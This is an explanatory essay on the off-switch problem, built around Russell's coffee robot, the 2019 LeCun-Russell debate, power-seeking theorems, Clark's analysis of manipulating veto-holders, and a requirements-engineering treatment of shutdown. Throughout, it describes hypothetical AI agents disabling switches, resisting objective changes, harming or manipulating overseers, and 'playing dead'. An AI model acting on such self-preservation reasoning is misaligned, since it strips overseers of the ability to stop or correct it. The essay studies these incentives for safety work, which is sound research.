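# The Midas problem in robot specifications: when a task implies disabling the off switch

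## The robot that must fetch the coffee

The coffee robot is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence, best known from the talks and writings of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Someone orders a robot with an off switch to fetch coffee. If the robot chooses its actions only by how likely they are to get the coffee delivered, it will prefer a plan that begins by disabling the switch, because being switched off would prevent the delivery. Nobody told the robot to protect itself or to let people stop it.

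Researchers use the case to discuss how people can keep control of capable machines, a concern that predates the example. In 1951 Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this remark. The coffee robot gives a reason to doubt that people will still be able to turn off the power.

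### The order, the switch and the inference

In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) summarized the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A person gives a robot an objective, meaning the quantity or condition that its plan has to achieve, which here is coffee in the person's hand. The robot searches for ways it might fail and finds that somebody could switch it off on the way. It therefore takes steps to prevent that, and the obvious one is to disable the switch.

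He presents the reasoning as the robot talking to itself, but the argument doesn't depend on the robot having an inner voice or fearing death. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the point with a robot that is, other things being equal, indifferent between life and death. Such a robot must still avoid death whenever dying would keep it from its goal. Staying switched on is a subgoal, useful for getting coffee just as walking to the counter is.

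The same reasoning can lead the robot to attack people. Later in the talk, Russell applied the argument to a PR2, a laboratory robot with a big red off switch on its back, and added that after disabling the switch it would probably taser the other people in Starbucks who might interfere. Disabling the switch removes one way the robot could fail, but a customer could still block the door or pull out the battery. Russell made a stronger claim in a debate with Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, which is reproduced in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*. He said that if a person has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person, the robot will necessarily press it. He called this a simple mathematical observation in a toy model.

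*You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, limits the inference to machines whose builders have taken no other measures to stop them from disabling the off switch, and which understand their situation well enough to see that being shut down would prevent them from fetching the coffee. A vacuum cleaner has no such understanding. *Fetch The Coffee!* describes a hypothetical "Javan Roomba", a cup holder on wheels whose programmers decided in advance nearly everything it can do, which does not include attacking a customer. The thought experiment concerns machines with enough options and foresight that disabling the switch is among the plans they compare.

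### The same story as a calculation

Most AI systems follow what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. Because a plan's outcome is rarely certain, the machine compares plans by expected value, the average value of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Some invented numbers show how this works for coffee. Let a delivered cup count 1 and no cup count 0. Suppose there are 2 chances in 100 that someone presses the switch during the trip, that nothing else can go wrong, and that disabling the switch costs nothing. Then

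- leaving the switch alone has expected value 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98;
- disabling it first has expected value 1.

The difference, 0.02, equals the probability that someone presses the off switch. It is the robot's only reason to disable the switch, and it is enough because the robot has no reason not to.

The robot usually computes a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. One policy might start with walking to the counter, taking the cup and walking back, while another disables the switch before doing the same. To compare policies, researchers often write the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. For the coffee robot, the states might be "at the desk", "at the counter", "carrying the cup", "cup delivered" and "switched off". The actions include walking, grasping and disabling the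 switch. The only reward comes with "cup delivered". Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this model represents the person by the switch only as the probability that the state changes from "carrying the cup" to "switched off". If the model treats a human as an ordinary part of the environment, her decision becomes a chance event with fixed odds, unconnected to whether the robot's action is good or bad for her. The robot can then learn no more about its conduct from her reaching for the switch than from a lightning strike. She may have seen a child running into the robot's path, but the model cannot represent that reason.

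### From an aside to a general claim

The coffee line began as an aside in a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell. The paper uses it once, in the introduction, and credits it to another 2016 work by Russell, then analyses a simple game between a human and a robot with an off switch. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, December 2016), an interview article, mentions coffee only as something a robot could learn that its owner likes, and discusses the off switch under a separate heading. The 2017 talk combined these elements into a story with an order, a robot and a café.

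Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) retells the coffee story. According to *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, in the book's version the goal of serving coffee carries an "implicit subgoal" of not being switched off, and once the machine acts on it, the machine is no longer under human control. LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that machines will have no drive for self-preservation or conquest unless people build one in. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from a chapter of the book, Russell answers that the machine will prevent a shutdown "not because it 'wants to stay alive'" but because it would otherwise fail at whatever people had asked for. His argument needs a task as harmless as fetching coffee because, if the task were conquest, a reader could blame the task for the robot's behavior.

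By 2020, Russell could fit the argument on a slide. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he goes in four lines from "I must fetch the coffee" to the disabled switch and the tasered customers. His later essays make the same inference without the café. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that a capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire physical and computational resources and defend against any attempt to interfere with its goal. This claim is much broader than the one about the switch, and the café example alone does not establish it, because a robot that has to cross a room and back gains little from extra computers.

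### Midas and Wiener's warning

Russell connects the robot to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Midas got exactly what he asked for. His food, drink and relatives turned to gold, and in Russell's telling he died in misery and starvation. Russell uses the term "King Midas problem" for any case where the objective we state does not match what we want, and he equates it with what researchers now call the value alignment problem.

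Russell pairs Midas with a sentence by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want. Russell's quotation omits the first half of the sentence, which limits the warning to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". Such a machine acts so fast that it finishes before people have the information to step in. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Nothing in the factory prevents the owner from stopping production, but he goes bankrupt over a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

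People might also be unable to interfere with the coffee robot because its own plan prevents them. Wiener thought a badly chosen purpose was most dangerous in machines that happened to be too fast to stop. If Russell's inference holds, even a slow machine will prevent people from interfering when it is capable and its objective doesn't mention the off switch.

Midas and the person who orders coffee still make different mistakes. Midas's objective was wrong because he did not want what he described, so he had to take the wish back or replace it. In Conn's interview, Russell imagines a robot that offers Midas a better wish, in which he points at an object, says a magic word, and only that object turns to gold. The person in the café does want coffee, so her objective is correct, but it is incomplete because it doesn't mention the off switch. She can keep the order and add to it.

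The Midas case and the off-switch case are not entirely distinct, since Midas could also have exempted food, drink and his daughter from his wish. Russell separates them when he introduces the off switch, saying that a wrong objective "is not the only part of the problem". A few sentences later he merges them, describing the whole problem as the single-minded, defensive pursuit of an objective that does not match human objectives. In his usage, then, the off-switch case is one instance of the King Midas problem, because the objective of only fetching coffee does not match the wishes of people who also want to be able to stop the robot.

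Distinguishing the two mistakes is still useful in practice, because a working switch limits the damage from a wrong objective, and the omission in the coffee order removes that protection. With a working switch, a Midas who sees his bread turn to gold can call a halt before he touches his daughter. Even a robot that understood human wishes perfectly would need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot may know exactly what a person values but lack a fact that she has, and so choose a course she knows to be disastrous.

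### What the order left out

Engineers build and check a system against a specification, a definitive description of what the system must and must not do. "Fetch the coffee" is far too incomplete to be one. *Fetch The Coffee!* lists some of what it leaves open: whose coffee, how much, now or when the others arrive, liquid or dry, whether the robot may freeze the coffee to avoid spills, and whether downloading a photograph of a cup would count. A human assistant settles all this without noticing. Russell, on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, asks what "fetch some coffee" means and answers that the order is evidence that, other things being equal, the speaker values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have assumed.

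Each unstated answer is an implicit requirement, something that people take for granted when they give a task. The two that matter most here are the shutdown requirement and a priority rule. The shutdown requirement is that authorised people can always switch the robot off and the robot does nothing to prevent this. The priority rule is that stopping the robot comes before fetching the coffee. The Midas problem in this case is that people get exactly the coffee they specified, but from a robot they can no longer stop.

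Making the robot clever enough to guess both requirements would not solve the problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would also understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems, but they don't affect which plan scores highest, because they involve things people value but left out of the objective. A coffee robot with an accurate model of the other customers would predict that they object to its behaviour, and the prediction would help it get past them.

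The requirement is also harder to word than it looks. After the TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether a robot could simply be hardwired to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. Russell called that a terrible idea and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool. Nobody wants the child to be able to switch the car off on the road. A rule limited to authorised people would avoid this problem, but it would have to specify who they are.

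The failure can be blamed on the fixed objective, the missing requirement or the robot's preferences. Russell blames the fixed objective. He told the TED audience that the failure follows from "having a concrete, definite objective". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his reason for not simply writing a longer objective, which is that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. On this view, the robot should be unsure what people want and should look to them to find out. LeCun's reply in the debate points to the missing requirement. He said that only in a fantasy world would people clever enough to build such machines give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". If he is right, the coffee order is an incomplete specification of a kind that engineers know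 how to complete, by stating the shutdown requirement and ranking it above the task. The third diagnosis concerns the robot's preferences. A robot that expects to lose something when a person presses the off switch has a reason to get around any rule that protects the switch, so its designers should give it preferences under which it loses nothing when the switch is pressed.

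## Whether a fixed objective is enough to make the robot resist

Russell blames the fixed objective and supports this with the toy MDP in which the robot presses a button to switch off a human who might switch it off. He described it in a 2019 Facebook discussion, which the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. The model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, so none of these can explain the result.

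### The toy problem in numbers

Russell gave no numbers, but the expected values work as they did for the switch in the café. If the human stops 1 trip in 100, going straight for the coffee is worth 0.99 and pressing the button first is worth 1. If the chance of a shutdown were one in a million, pressing it first would still be worth one in a million more, which is why Russell could say "however small".

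The result depends on the robot losing nothing by pressing the button. Suppose that pressing it takes one extra step, and that each step of waiting multiplies the value of a reward by g, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If the straight trip takes n steps and the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 100, going straight is worth 0.99 × gⁿ and pressing first is worth gⁿ⁺¹. Dividing both by gⁿ shows that the robot presses the button only if g exceeds 0.99. With g at 0.999, it presses the button when the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 100 but not when the chance is 1 in 10,000. In general, a delay of one step is worthwhile only when the chance of a shutdown is greater than 1 − g.

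Risk has the same effect as delay. If an attempt to disable the human succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends with the robot switched off, the attempt is worth q, so q must exceed 0.99 for the robot to prefer it. A robot with a 95% chance of success does better to fetch the coffee and risk being switched off.

So the robot resists any threat to the coffee, "however small", if resisting has no downside. Otherwise, it resists only if the threat outweighs the downside.

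### Mild means and lethal ones

The objective does not distinguish gentle ways of staying on from violent ones. Suppose the MDP has three buttons: one disconnects the switch, one locks the café door so that nobody can reach the robot, and one kills the person. If each works for certain and takes no time, each is worth exactly 1, and the robot has no reason to choose the lethal button or to avoid it. A small difference between the buttons can then determine which one it presses. If locking the door takes two steps and killing takes one, killing is worth g and locking is worth g², which is less for any g between 0 and 1.

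Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took LeCun's side in the 2019 exchange, thought the flaw in Russell's argument was the assumption that killing the human would be the robot's optimal solution. He argued that a robot with limited powers would risk retaliation, while an omnipotent one would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. He guessed that scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are vanishingly rare, close to "a set of measure 0". He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638.

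Russell replied that switching off the human is optimal in the MDP as he had defined it. He added that people are also trying to avoid a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off. Zador has a point about the word "necessarily", since the robot has to use the lethal button only because Russell's model gives it no other way to protect itself. A robot that could use the forcefield instead would be less likely to kill, but it would still violate the shutdown requirement just as completely.

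### From coffee to most objectives

Any reward that the robot can collect only while running would give the same result as the reward for coffee. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that he started from microeconomics rather than machine psychology. He concluded that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, keep its goal from being changed, gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its main goal. His opening example was a chess-playing robot. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and these need not involve any feeling.

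The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that agents with quite different goals are likely to pursue them. He wrote that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents that do not value their own survival for its own sake would "care instrumentally to some degree" about it.

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of their argument for Markov decision processes (MDPs). It fixes the states and the possible moves, then considers how many reward functions make a given move optimal. As a simplified example, suppose a robot can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "switched off", and that only its long-run average reward counts. It will head for the state with the highest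 reward. For any assignment of rewards that makes "switched off" the best state, there are nine ways to swap its reward with another state's, and each makes that other state the best. If nothing favours one state over another in advance, shutdown is therefore the best state in one case out of ten. The theorems generalise this swap. When the options on one side of a choice include a copy of those on the other side, plus others, most reward functions favour the larger side.

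Turner and colleagues also measure power, roughly as the best score an agent can reach from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state averages 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3. As in the coffee example, foresight matters. At a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, and in their example the direction with more options is no more likely to be optimal than the other.

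"Most reward functions" is a weaker claim than it may sound, because engineers don't choose reward functions at random. The theorem can't show that a particular objective belongs to the majority, though for coffee the calculation with 0.99 and 1 does. The theorem does suggest that someone who writes an objective without thinking about shutdown is unlikely to end up with one that favours it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) attributes part of the result to how shutdown is modelled. Many decision problems represent it as a single state that leads only back to itself, and only a very particular reward function would make an agent go there. The same paper finds that Turner and colleagues move from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity without extended argument. That gap matters for claims about catastrophe, but once the robot avoids shutdown, the person in the café has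 already lost the ability to turn it off, which she took for granted.

The theorem also describes optimal policies, which trained systems may not have. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Clark also reports a philosophical objection by Gallow, who finds that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards some choices but do not guarantee them. Gallow would not give "better than even odds" that such an agent makes choices that promote its survival.

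A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley avoids the counting. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, states it for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thornley assumes that the agent has coherent preferences, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press. The coffee robot gets a cup only if the button stays unpressed, so it prevents the press.

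A fixed objective can also make an agent shut itself down. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe an agent from earlier work whose reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else, so it shuts down as soon as it can. They note that this is fairly safe but not very useful. A fixed objective is therefore not enough by itself to make a machine resist. The machine has a reason to resist when it scores better running than stopped, and someone who wants coffee will normally give the robot an objective of that kind.

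### What a human veto costs the machine

*The Veto Variable* is a single-author preprint by Clark, who revised it through forty-five rounds of criticism by panels of language models and does not present that process as peer review. Clark writes X* for what an agent would expect to achieve if nobody overrode it, v for the probability that somebody does, and L for the expected loss when that happens. The agent can then expect X* − vL. For the coffee robot, X* is 1, v is 0.01 and L is 1, which gives the familiar 0.99. Clark admits that this formula is nearly true by definition and that it gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. The paper's account of when the veto counts as a loss at all is more useful.

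A fixed objective makes the robot resist only if the robot is "settled", meaning that it assumes human intervention won't correct anything. The coffee example shows why certainty about the objective is not enough. Suppose the person still presses the switch on 1 trip in 100, but these are exactly the trips on which a loose wheel would have made the robot drop the cup. She stops it, tightens the wheel and sends it out again. If the delay doesn't reduce the reward, leaving the switch alone is now worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.99. The objective is still fixed and the robot is just as certain of it, but the switch now helps it get coffee. This can't happen in Russell's MDP, because a shutdown there ends the trip and never leads to a repair.

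Even a settled agent has several ways to respond. It can comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers so that they intervene less, or remove them. Clark scores each response against compliance as

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the chance that the response works, Δ the part of the expected loss that it recovers, c its cost, p the chance that it provokes an intervention, d the expected loss the agent already faces, and d′ the loss from a provoked intervention. Suppose the coffee robot can remove the person at no cost, with a 95 in 100 chance of success, and that people switch it off if it fails. The result is 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.01), or −0.04, so the robot complies. For removal, Clark also subtracts whatever the people were supplying. In a café that includes the barista, and a robot that has disabled everyone who might interfere has nobody left to make the coffee.

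By this arithmetic, violence is a poor plan in many ordinary settings. The arithmetic is less reassuring about quiet methods, because talking the person out of using the switch might recover most of the 0.01 with little risk of provoking her. Clark says that when no available response would yield a net gain, the agent has "a regret" and not an incentive.

Clark's other main claim is that even a good objective may not deter a machine from manipulating the few people who hold the veto. If the objective is human welfare, correctly specified, the machine has no reason to remove humanity, because that would defeat the objective. But manipulating the veto-holders may reduce human welfare little or not at all. Clark assumes there are about 20,000 of them, roughly the staff of the frontier laboratories and their regulators, out of 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. If the objective adds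 up everyone's welfare, even destroying all the welfare of those 20,000 would lower the total by only that fraction, a loss that would deter only manipulation that gains less.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that manipulation harms only the people manipulated and that the machine's best achievement is as large as the population's whole welfare. It fails if the objective forbids manipulation or counts losing control of the machine as a harm to everyone the machine governs. Clark concedes that few developed theories of welfare meet his conditions. He thinks the result still matters because designers tend to write down the welfare they can measure, and control over a machine is easy to leave out of a measurement.

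### The case against the coffee robot

LeCun and Zador had started the 2019 exchange with the *Scientific American* article "Don't fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence, they wrote, doesn't generate that drive any more than horns do, so a machine will have it only if someone builds it in.

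LeCun said that he understood the coffee argument but thought it irrelevant to any machine that competent people would build. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when engineers fit brakes for that reason. The equivalent for a robot is a safeguard term in its objective, and LeCun considered the behaviour Russell feared "easily avoidable by simple terms" of this kind. He is right in the numerical example, where a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch lowers the value of disabling it to 0.98, below the 0.99 for going straight. Finding a penalty that works in every situation is harder.

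He also expected the urge to survive to be weak and short-lived. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on and people can turn it off. He argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired objectives do. As evidence, he gave the orangutan, a non-social animal that could presumably profit from dominating others but does not try to.

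LeCun accepted that designers might make mistakes at first. Early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and engineers fixed these faults as they appeared. Societies correct children through education, and people and companies through law. Machines should be easier to correct, because their makers can change the objective directly. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge of a machine could teach it to behave without reprogramming. If all this failed, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and people could build a second machine designed only to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win if both had similar computing resources.

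Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, found it odd to imagine a robot that could kill people or prevent its own shutdown but had no guidelines. She expected its builders to give it priorities that put a human life above getting coffee. She thought aligning machines with human values was difficult but that research could make progress on it.

Thorstad gives a more formal version of this position. The usual argument shows that self-preservation helps with a given goal, but an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and what helps with one can conflict with the others. Without knowing the agent's goals and how much weight each has, we can't conclude that it will avoid shutdown. Thornley's theorem holds for a robot whose only goal is coffee, but the calculation has to be redone for the robot that Rossi expects people to build.

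### Russell's replies

When Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, Russell answered that people do it "all the time". His examples of the standard model included systems that select social media content to maximise clicks. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance. Richard Mallah, who sided with Russell, added that commercial pressure pushes people to sell a system before it is safe enough.

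LeCun cited Facebook, his employer, as a case where correction had worked. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took the same facts as proof of his own point, because Facebook's platform was not very intelligent but very powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its makers had given it the wrong objective. The case supports Russell in that competent people did choose a bad objective, which LeCun had said would take extreme stupidity in the case of a super-powerful machine. But they also changed it when the effects became clear, as LeCun said they would.

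They could do so because the software did nothing to keep its objective from being changed. The two positions differ on whether a robot would resist such a change. LeCun thought both sides might accept that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them when bad effects emerge. He suggested that the remaining disagreement was about the risk of inadvertently building powerful systems with objectives that are badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's inference offers an explanation of how that could happen. If a new objective would lead the robot to fetch less coffee, the change is a loss under its present objective, so the robot has the same reason to prevent it as to prevent a shutdown. Omohundro had included both kinds of resistance in his list. The car analogy fails here too, because a car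 never plans a route on which its driver cannot reach the brake.

LeCun's remark about the delivered cup holds for a single errand, because after delivery the toy MDP contains no more reward and the robot gains nothing by staying on. Under a standing order, later deliveries still carry reward. Suppose the robot brings one cup a day, each day carries a 0.01 chance of permanent shutdown before the delivery, and disabling the switch takes the whole first day. If each day of waiting multiplies a cup's value by g, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99g), and disabling it is worth g/(1 − g). Disabling the switch is better when g is above about 0.904. This threshold is much lower than 0.99 because giving up one cup protects all the later ones.

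The claim that subgoals are weak also needs restating for a machine that maximises expected value. Its subgoal of staying on is exactly as strong as the expected loss from a shutdown, which is 0.01 of a cup when a press is unlikely and nearly a whole cup when somebody is reaching for the switch. An orangutan's restraint is therefore little evidence of how such a machine would behave.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and the values they hold. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success and Russell was not, given the harm failure might do. Bengio was hopeful about training machines in human values. He also warned that even if safeguards exist, somebody careless or greedy for power may leave them out, a problem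 that neither Russell's MDP nor LeCun's brakes addresses. As machines become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react, which weakens the case for correcting faults as they come up.

### Whether understanding the order brings safeguards with it

*Fetch The Coffee!*, written shortly after the exchange, tries to give LeCun a better argument than his own. Its author agrees that the coffee robot example wins the debate as it stands, but suspects that it conflates two machines. In the toy MDP, "kill a human" is just a label on a button, and the machine that presses it is no more sinister than factory equipment that crushes someone who steps into it. The robot that listeners imagine is a "Promethean Servant", which can carry out requests it was never trained for, from fetching coffee to finding a cure for Alzheimer's.

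To fetch coffee, the Servant has to settle what the order leaves open, such as the amount and the route, from general principles about language, people and physical objects. For Russell's argument to work, those same principles must lead it to conclude wrongly that the errand still counts as a success if someone dies on the way. The post argues that a theory in which the machine gets nearly everything right but this one thing wrong is more complicated, and so less likely, than one in which it gets everything right. A generally intelligent machine might therefore have safeguards without anyone adding them separately. The Servant's real objective would also be to fulfil requests, and it would have to infer what each request means from evidence. That makes it hard to avoid some uncertainty about the objective, which is the remedy Russell himself recommends.

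One commenter replied that this considers the wrong objective. The Servant may fetch coffee flawlessly and explain its plan beforehand, because both count as satisfying requests. The danger is in how it would maximise satisfied requests overall. The commenter imagines it in the basement, breeding creatures that constantly make easy requests. A robot that interprets "fetch the coffee" well can still have a reason to disable the switch, because it can't satisfy requests while it is off.

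Another commenter compared LeCun to someone who has a proof that typing random characters into a computer is likely to make it explode, says he would never type random characters, and goes back to writing his paper. The sensible response would be to find out which inputs make it explode. Someone replied that LeCun probably thinks nearly all inputs are harmless and only a few foolish ones are dangerous. On that reading, the dispute is about how many of the objectives that competent people would actually write give a machine reason to resist. Turner and colleagues counted over all possible rewards, and nobody in the exchange had a count for the objectives competent people would write.

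### What each side has to assume

Russell's conclusion holds only if the planner represents its own shutdown. In 2019, LeCun called the whole debate premature, saying that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, he said, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Language models can now at least do the reasoning. Clark gave eight of them, each from a different developer, a bare statement of his premises and asked what follows. Of 79 answers, 76 concluded that possible intervention lowers the expected achievement of the goal, and 60 concluded that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. Six of the eight models gave the full argument in most of their answers. A single AI model scored all the answers, and Clark says the test is not evidence of what any deployed system wants. Separate experiments are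 needed to find out whether such systems resist shutdown.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a preference for continuing from resistance, which requires an implemented policy and available actions that can affect the interruption. It adds that continuing is not always useful even to a machine with a fixed task, since another system may take over the work. If a second robot will bring the coffee whenever the first one stops, the first loses nothing by being shut down, provided that its objective is to have the cup on the desk and not to deliver it itself.

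Finally, the planner has to maximise without limit. Suppose the robot only has to get the coffee with a probability of at least 0.95. Going straight reaches 0.99, so the remaining 0.01 gives the robot no reason to touch the switch. Clark accepts that machines which stop improving at a threshold may fall outside his argument. But they are not automatically safe, because disabling the switch also meets the 0.95 target, and the robot may still choose it unless something else decides between the plans. Clark also notes that later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the power-seeking results to some decision rules that don't maximise.

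LeCun's argument depends on designers thinking of the safeguard, wording it to cover locked doors and persuasion as well as the switch, and giving it enough weight. The safeguard must also keep working outside the laboratory, and Gunter and colleagues offer some support for that. They prove that if every policy close to optimal in an MDP reaches a shutdown state in fewer than N steps on average, then policies close enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar MDP do so in fewer than N + 1. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but which the agent can leave again. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and a machine that passed every test before the change may then never shut down.

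## The view that a requirement was left out

Software engineers use requirements engineering to work out what a system must do before anyone builds it. In these terms, the coffee robot does what its specification says, and the fault is in the specification. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, made this diagnosis for Midas and for Nick Bostrom's paperclip maker, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that is ordered to make paperclips, defeats the people who try to shut it off and turns the whole world into paperclips. They treated the wish and the order as requirements stated too imprecisely, and they believed they were the first to describe AI safety this way.

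A requirement can be ambiguous or incomplete. "Can you produce paperclips?" is ambiguous, since it may be a question or a request. Formal logic removes much of the ambiguity, but somebody still has to define which physical objects count as paperclips, and the definition may contain loopholes. The main problem with the coffee order is incompleteness, for which Kaindl and Ferdigg saw no general solution in their field.

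In a follow-up paper, *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) distinguish telling a finished machine what each task requires from working out the requirements while building it. They doubt that anyone can specify a task perfectly, and add that a malevolent machine could ignore even a perfect specification. So they want the requirements worked out during construction. In the café, the builder would then be responsible for the shutdown requirement, and the customer could still ask for coffee in four words.

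Kaindl and Ferdigg then ask how much of this work their discipline can do. They use Bostrom's division of safety methods into capability control, which limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes confining the machine and fitting tripwires that shut it down when they detect dangerous activity. Kaindl and Ferdigg think engineers can write such measures as constraints using existing theory and practice, but they expect motivation selection to be much harder. An off switch is a form of capability control, but the robot's reason for disabling it comes from its goals.

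Kaindl and Ferdigg's doubt about goals comes from how the field's theory defines its task. In the version they use, engineers start from assumptions about the world, the goals of the people involved, quality constraints and preferences, and look for plans that satisfy them. All the goals belong to people, and the theory doesn't cover goals that the machine forms and changes while it runs, so Kaindl and Ferdigg call for an extended one. The coffee robot example may not need the extension, because the robot's subgoal of staying on follows from the order and some facts about the café, and an older, simpler scheme can already represent the order and those facts.

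### What the world does and what the machine must do

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed that scheme at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s. Zave sums up its main idea by saying that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". The customer wants coffee in her hand, which is a fact about the café and not about the robot's motors. In the notation of Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, the scheme uses three descriptions:

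- R, the requirement, is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to make true.
- E, the domain knowledge, is what holds in the world whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, is how the machine must behave where it meets the world.

The engineer has succeeded when E, S ⊢ R, meaning that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the world.

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) derive a specification for a zoo turnstile from the requirement that entries never exceed payments. The turnstile's software cannot detect an entry or make anyone pay, but it can lock the barrier. Visitors must push the barrier before they can enter, and nobody can push it while it is locked. The mechanism also guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. The specification therefore requires the software to lock an open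 barrier within 760 milliseconds once there have been as many pushes as coins. Together with the facts about the barrier, this ensures that nobody enters without paying.

For the coffee robot, R is that coffee reaches the customer's hand. E includes the facts that the café sells coffee at the counter and that pressing the off switch stops the robot. Under S, the robot goes to the counter, pays, takes the cup and carries it back. R does not follow from E and S, because somebody may press the switch on the way. The engineer could add to E that nobody will press it, but that is false on some trips. The alternative is to strengthen S until no press can stop the robot.

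Jackson and Zave take R and E as given and look for an S that, together with E, ensures R. At the zoo this leads to a lock that keeps out visitors who have not paid, and in the café it leads to a robot that keeps people away from its switch. An engineer working by hand would reject the robot's behavior because she knows what people expect of a robot. A program that searches for S uses only R and E, and neither forbids that behavior.

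The engineer in this example included the switch in E, as the statement that pressing it stops the robot. But E is for conditions that hold, in Jackson's words, "irrespective of the properties and behaviour of the machine". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on Zave and Jackson's work, similarly defines such statements as describing the world "without or in spite of the machine". The statement about the switch fits these definitions when the machine is a turnstile controller, which cannot tamper with its own power supply. A robot with hands can make it false, so the statement belongs in R, as something the robot has to keep true. Once R also contains the shutdown requirement, the version of S that blocks the switch no longer satisfies R.

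Mistaken assumptions in E have caused accidents before. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres slide on water. He recommends negating each doubtful assumption and looking for anything that could make the negation true. For the off switch, this search might turn up a broken wire, a customer who cannot reach the button, or a robot that has cut the wire. An engineer used to looking for bad weather and worn parts will find the last of these only if she counts the robot itself as a possible cause.

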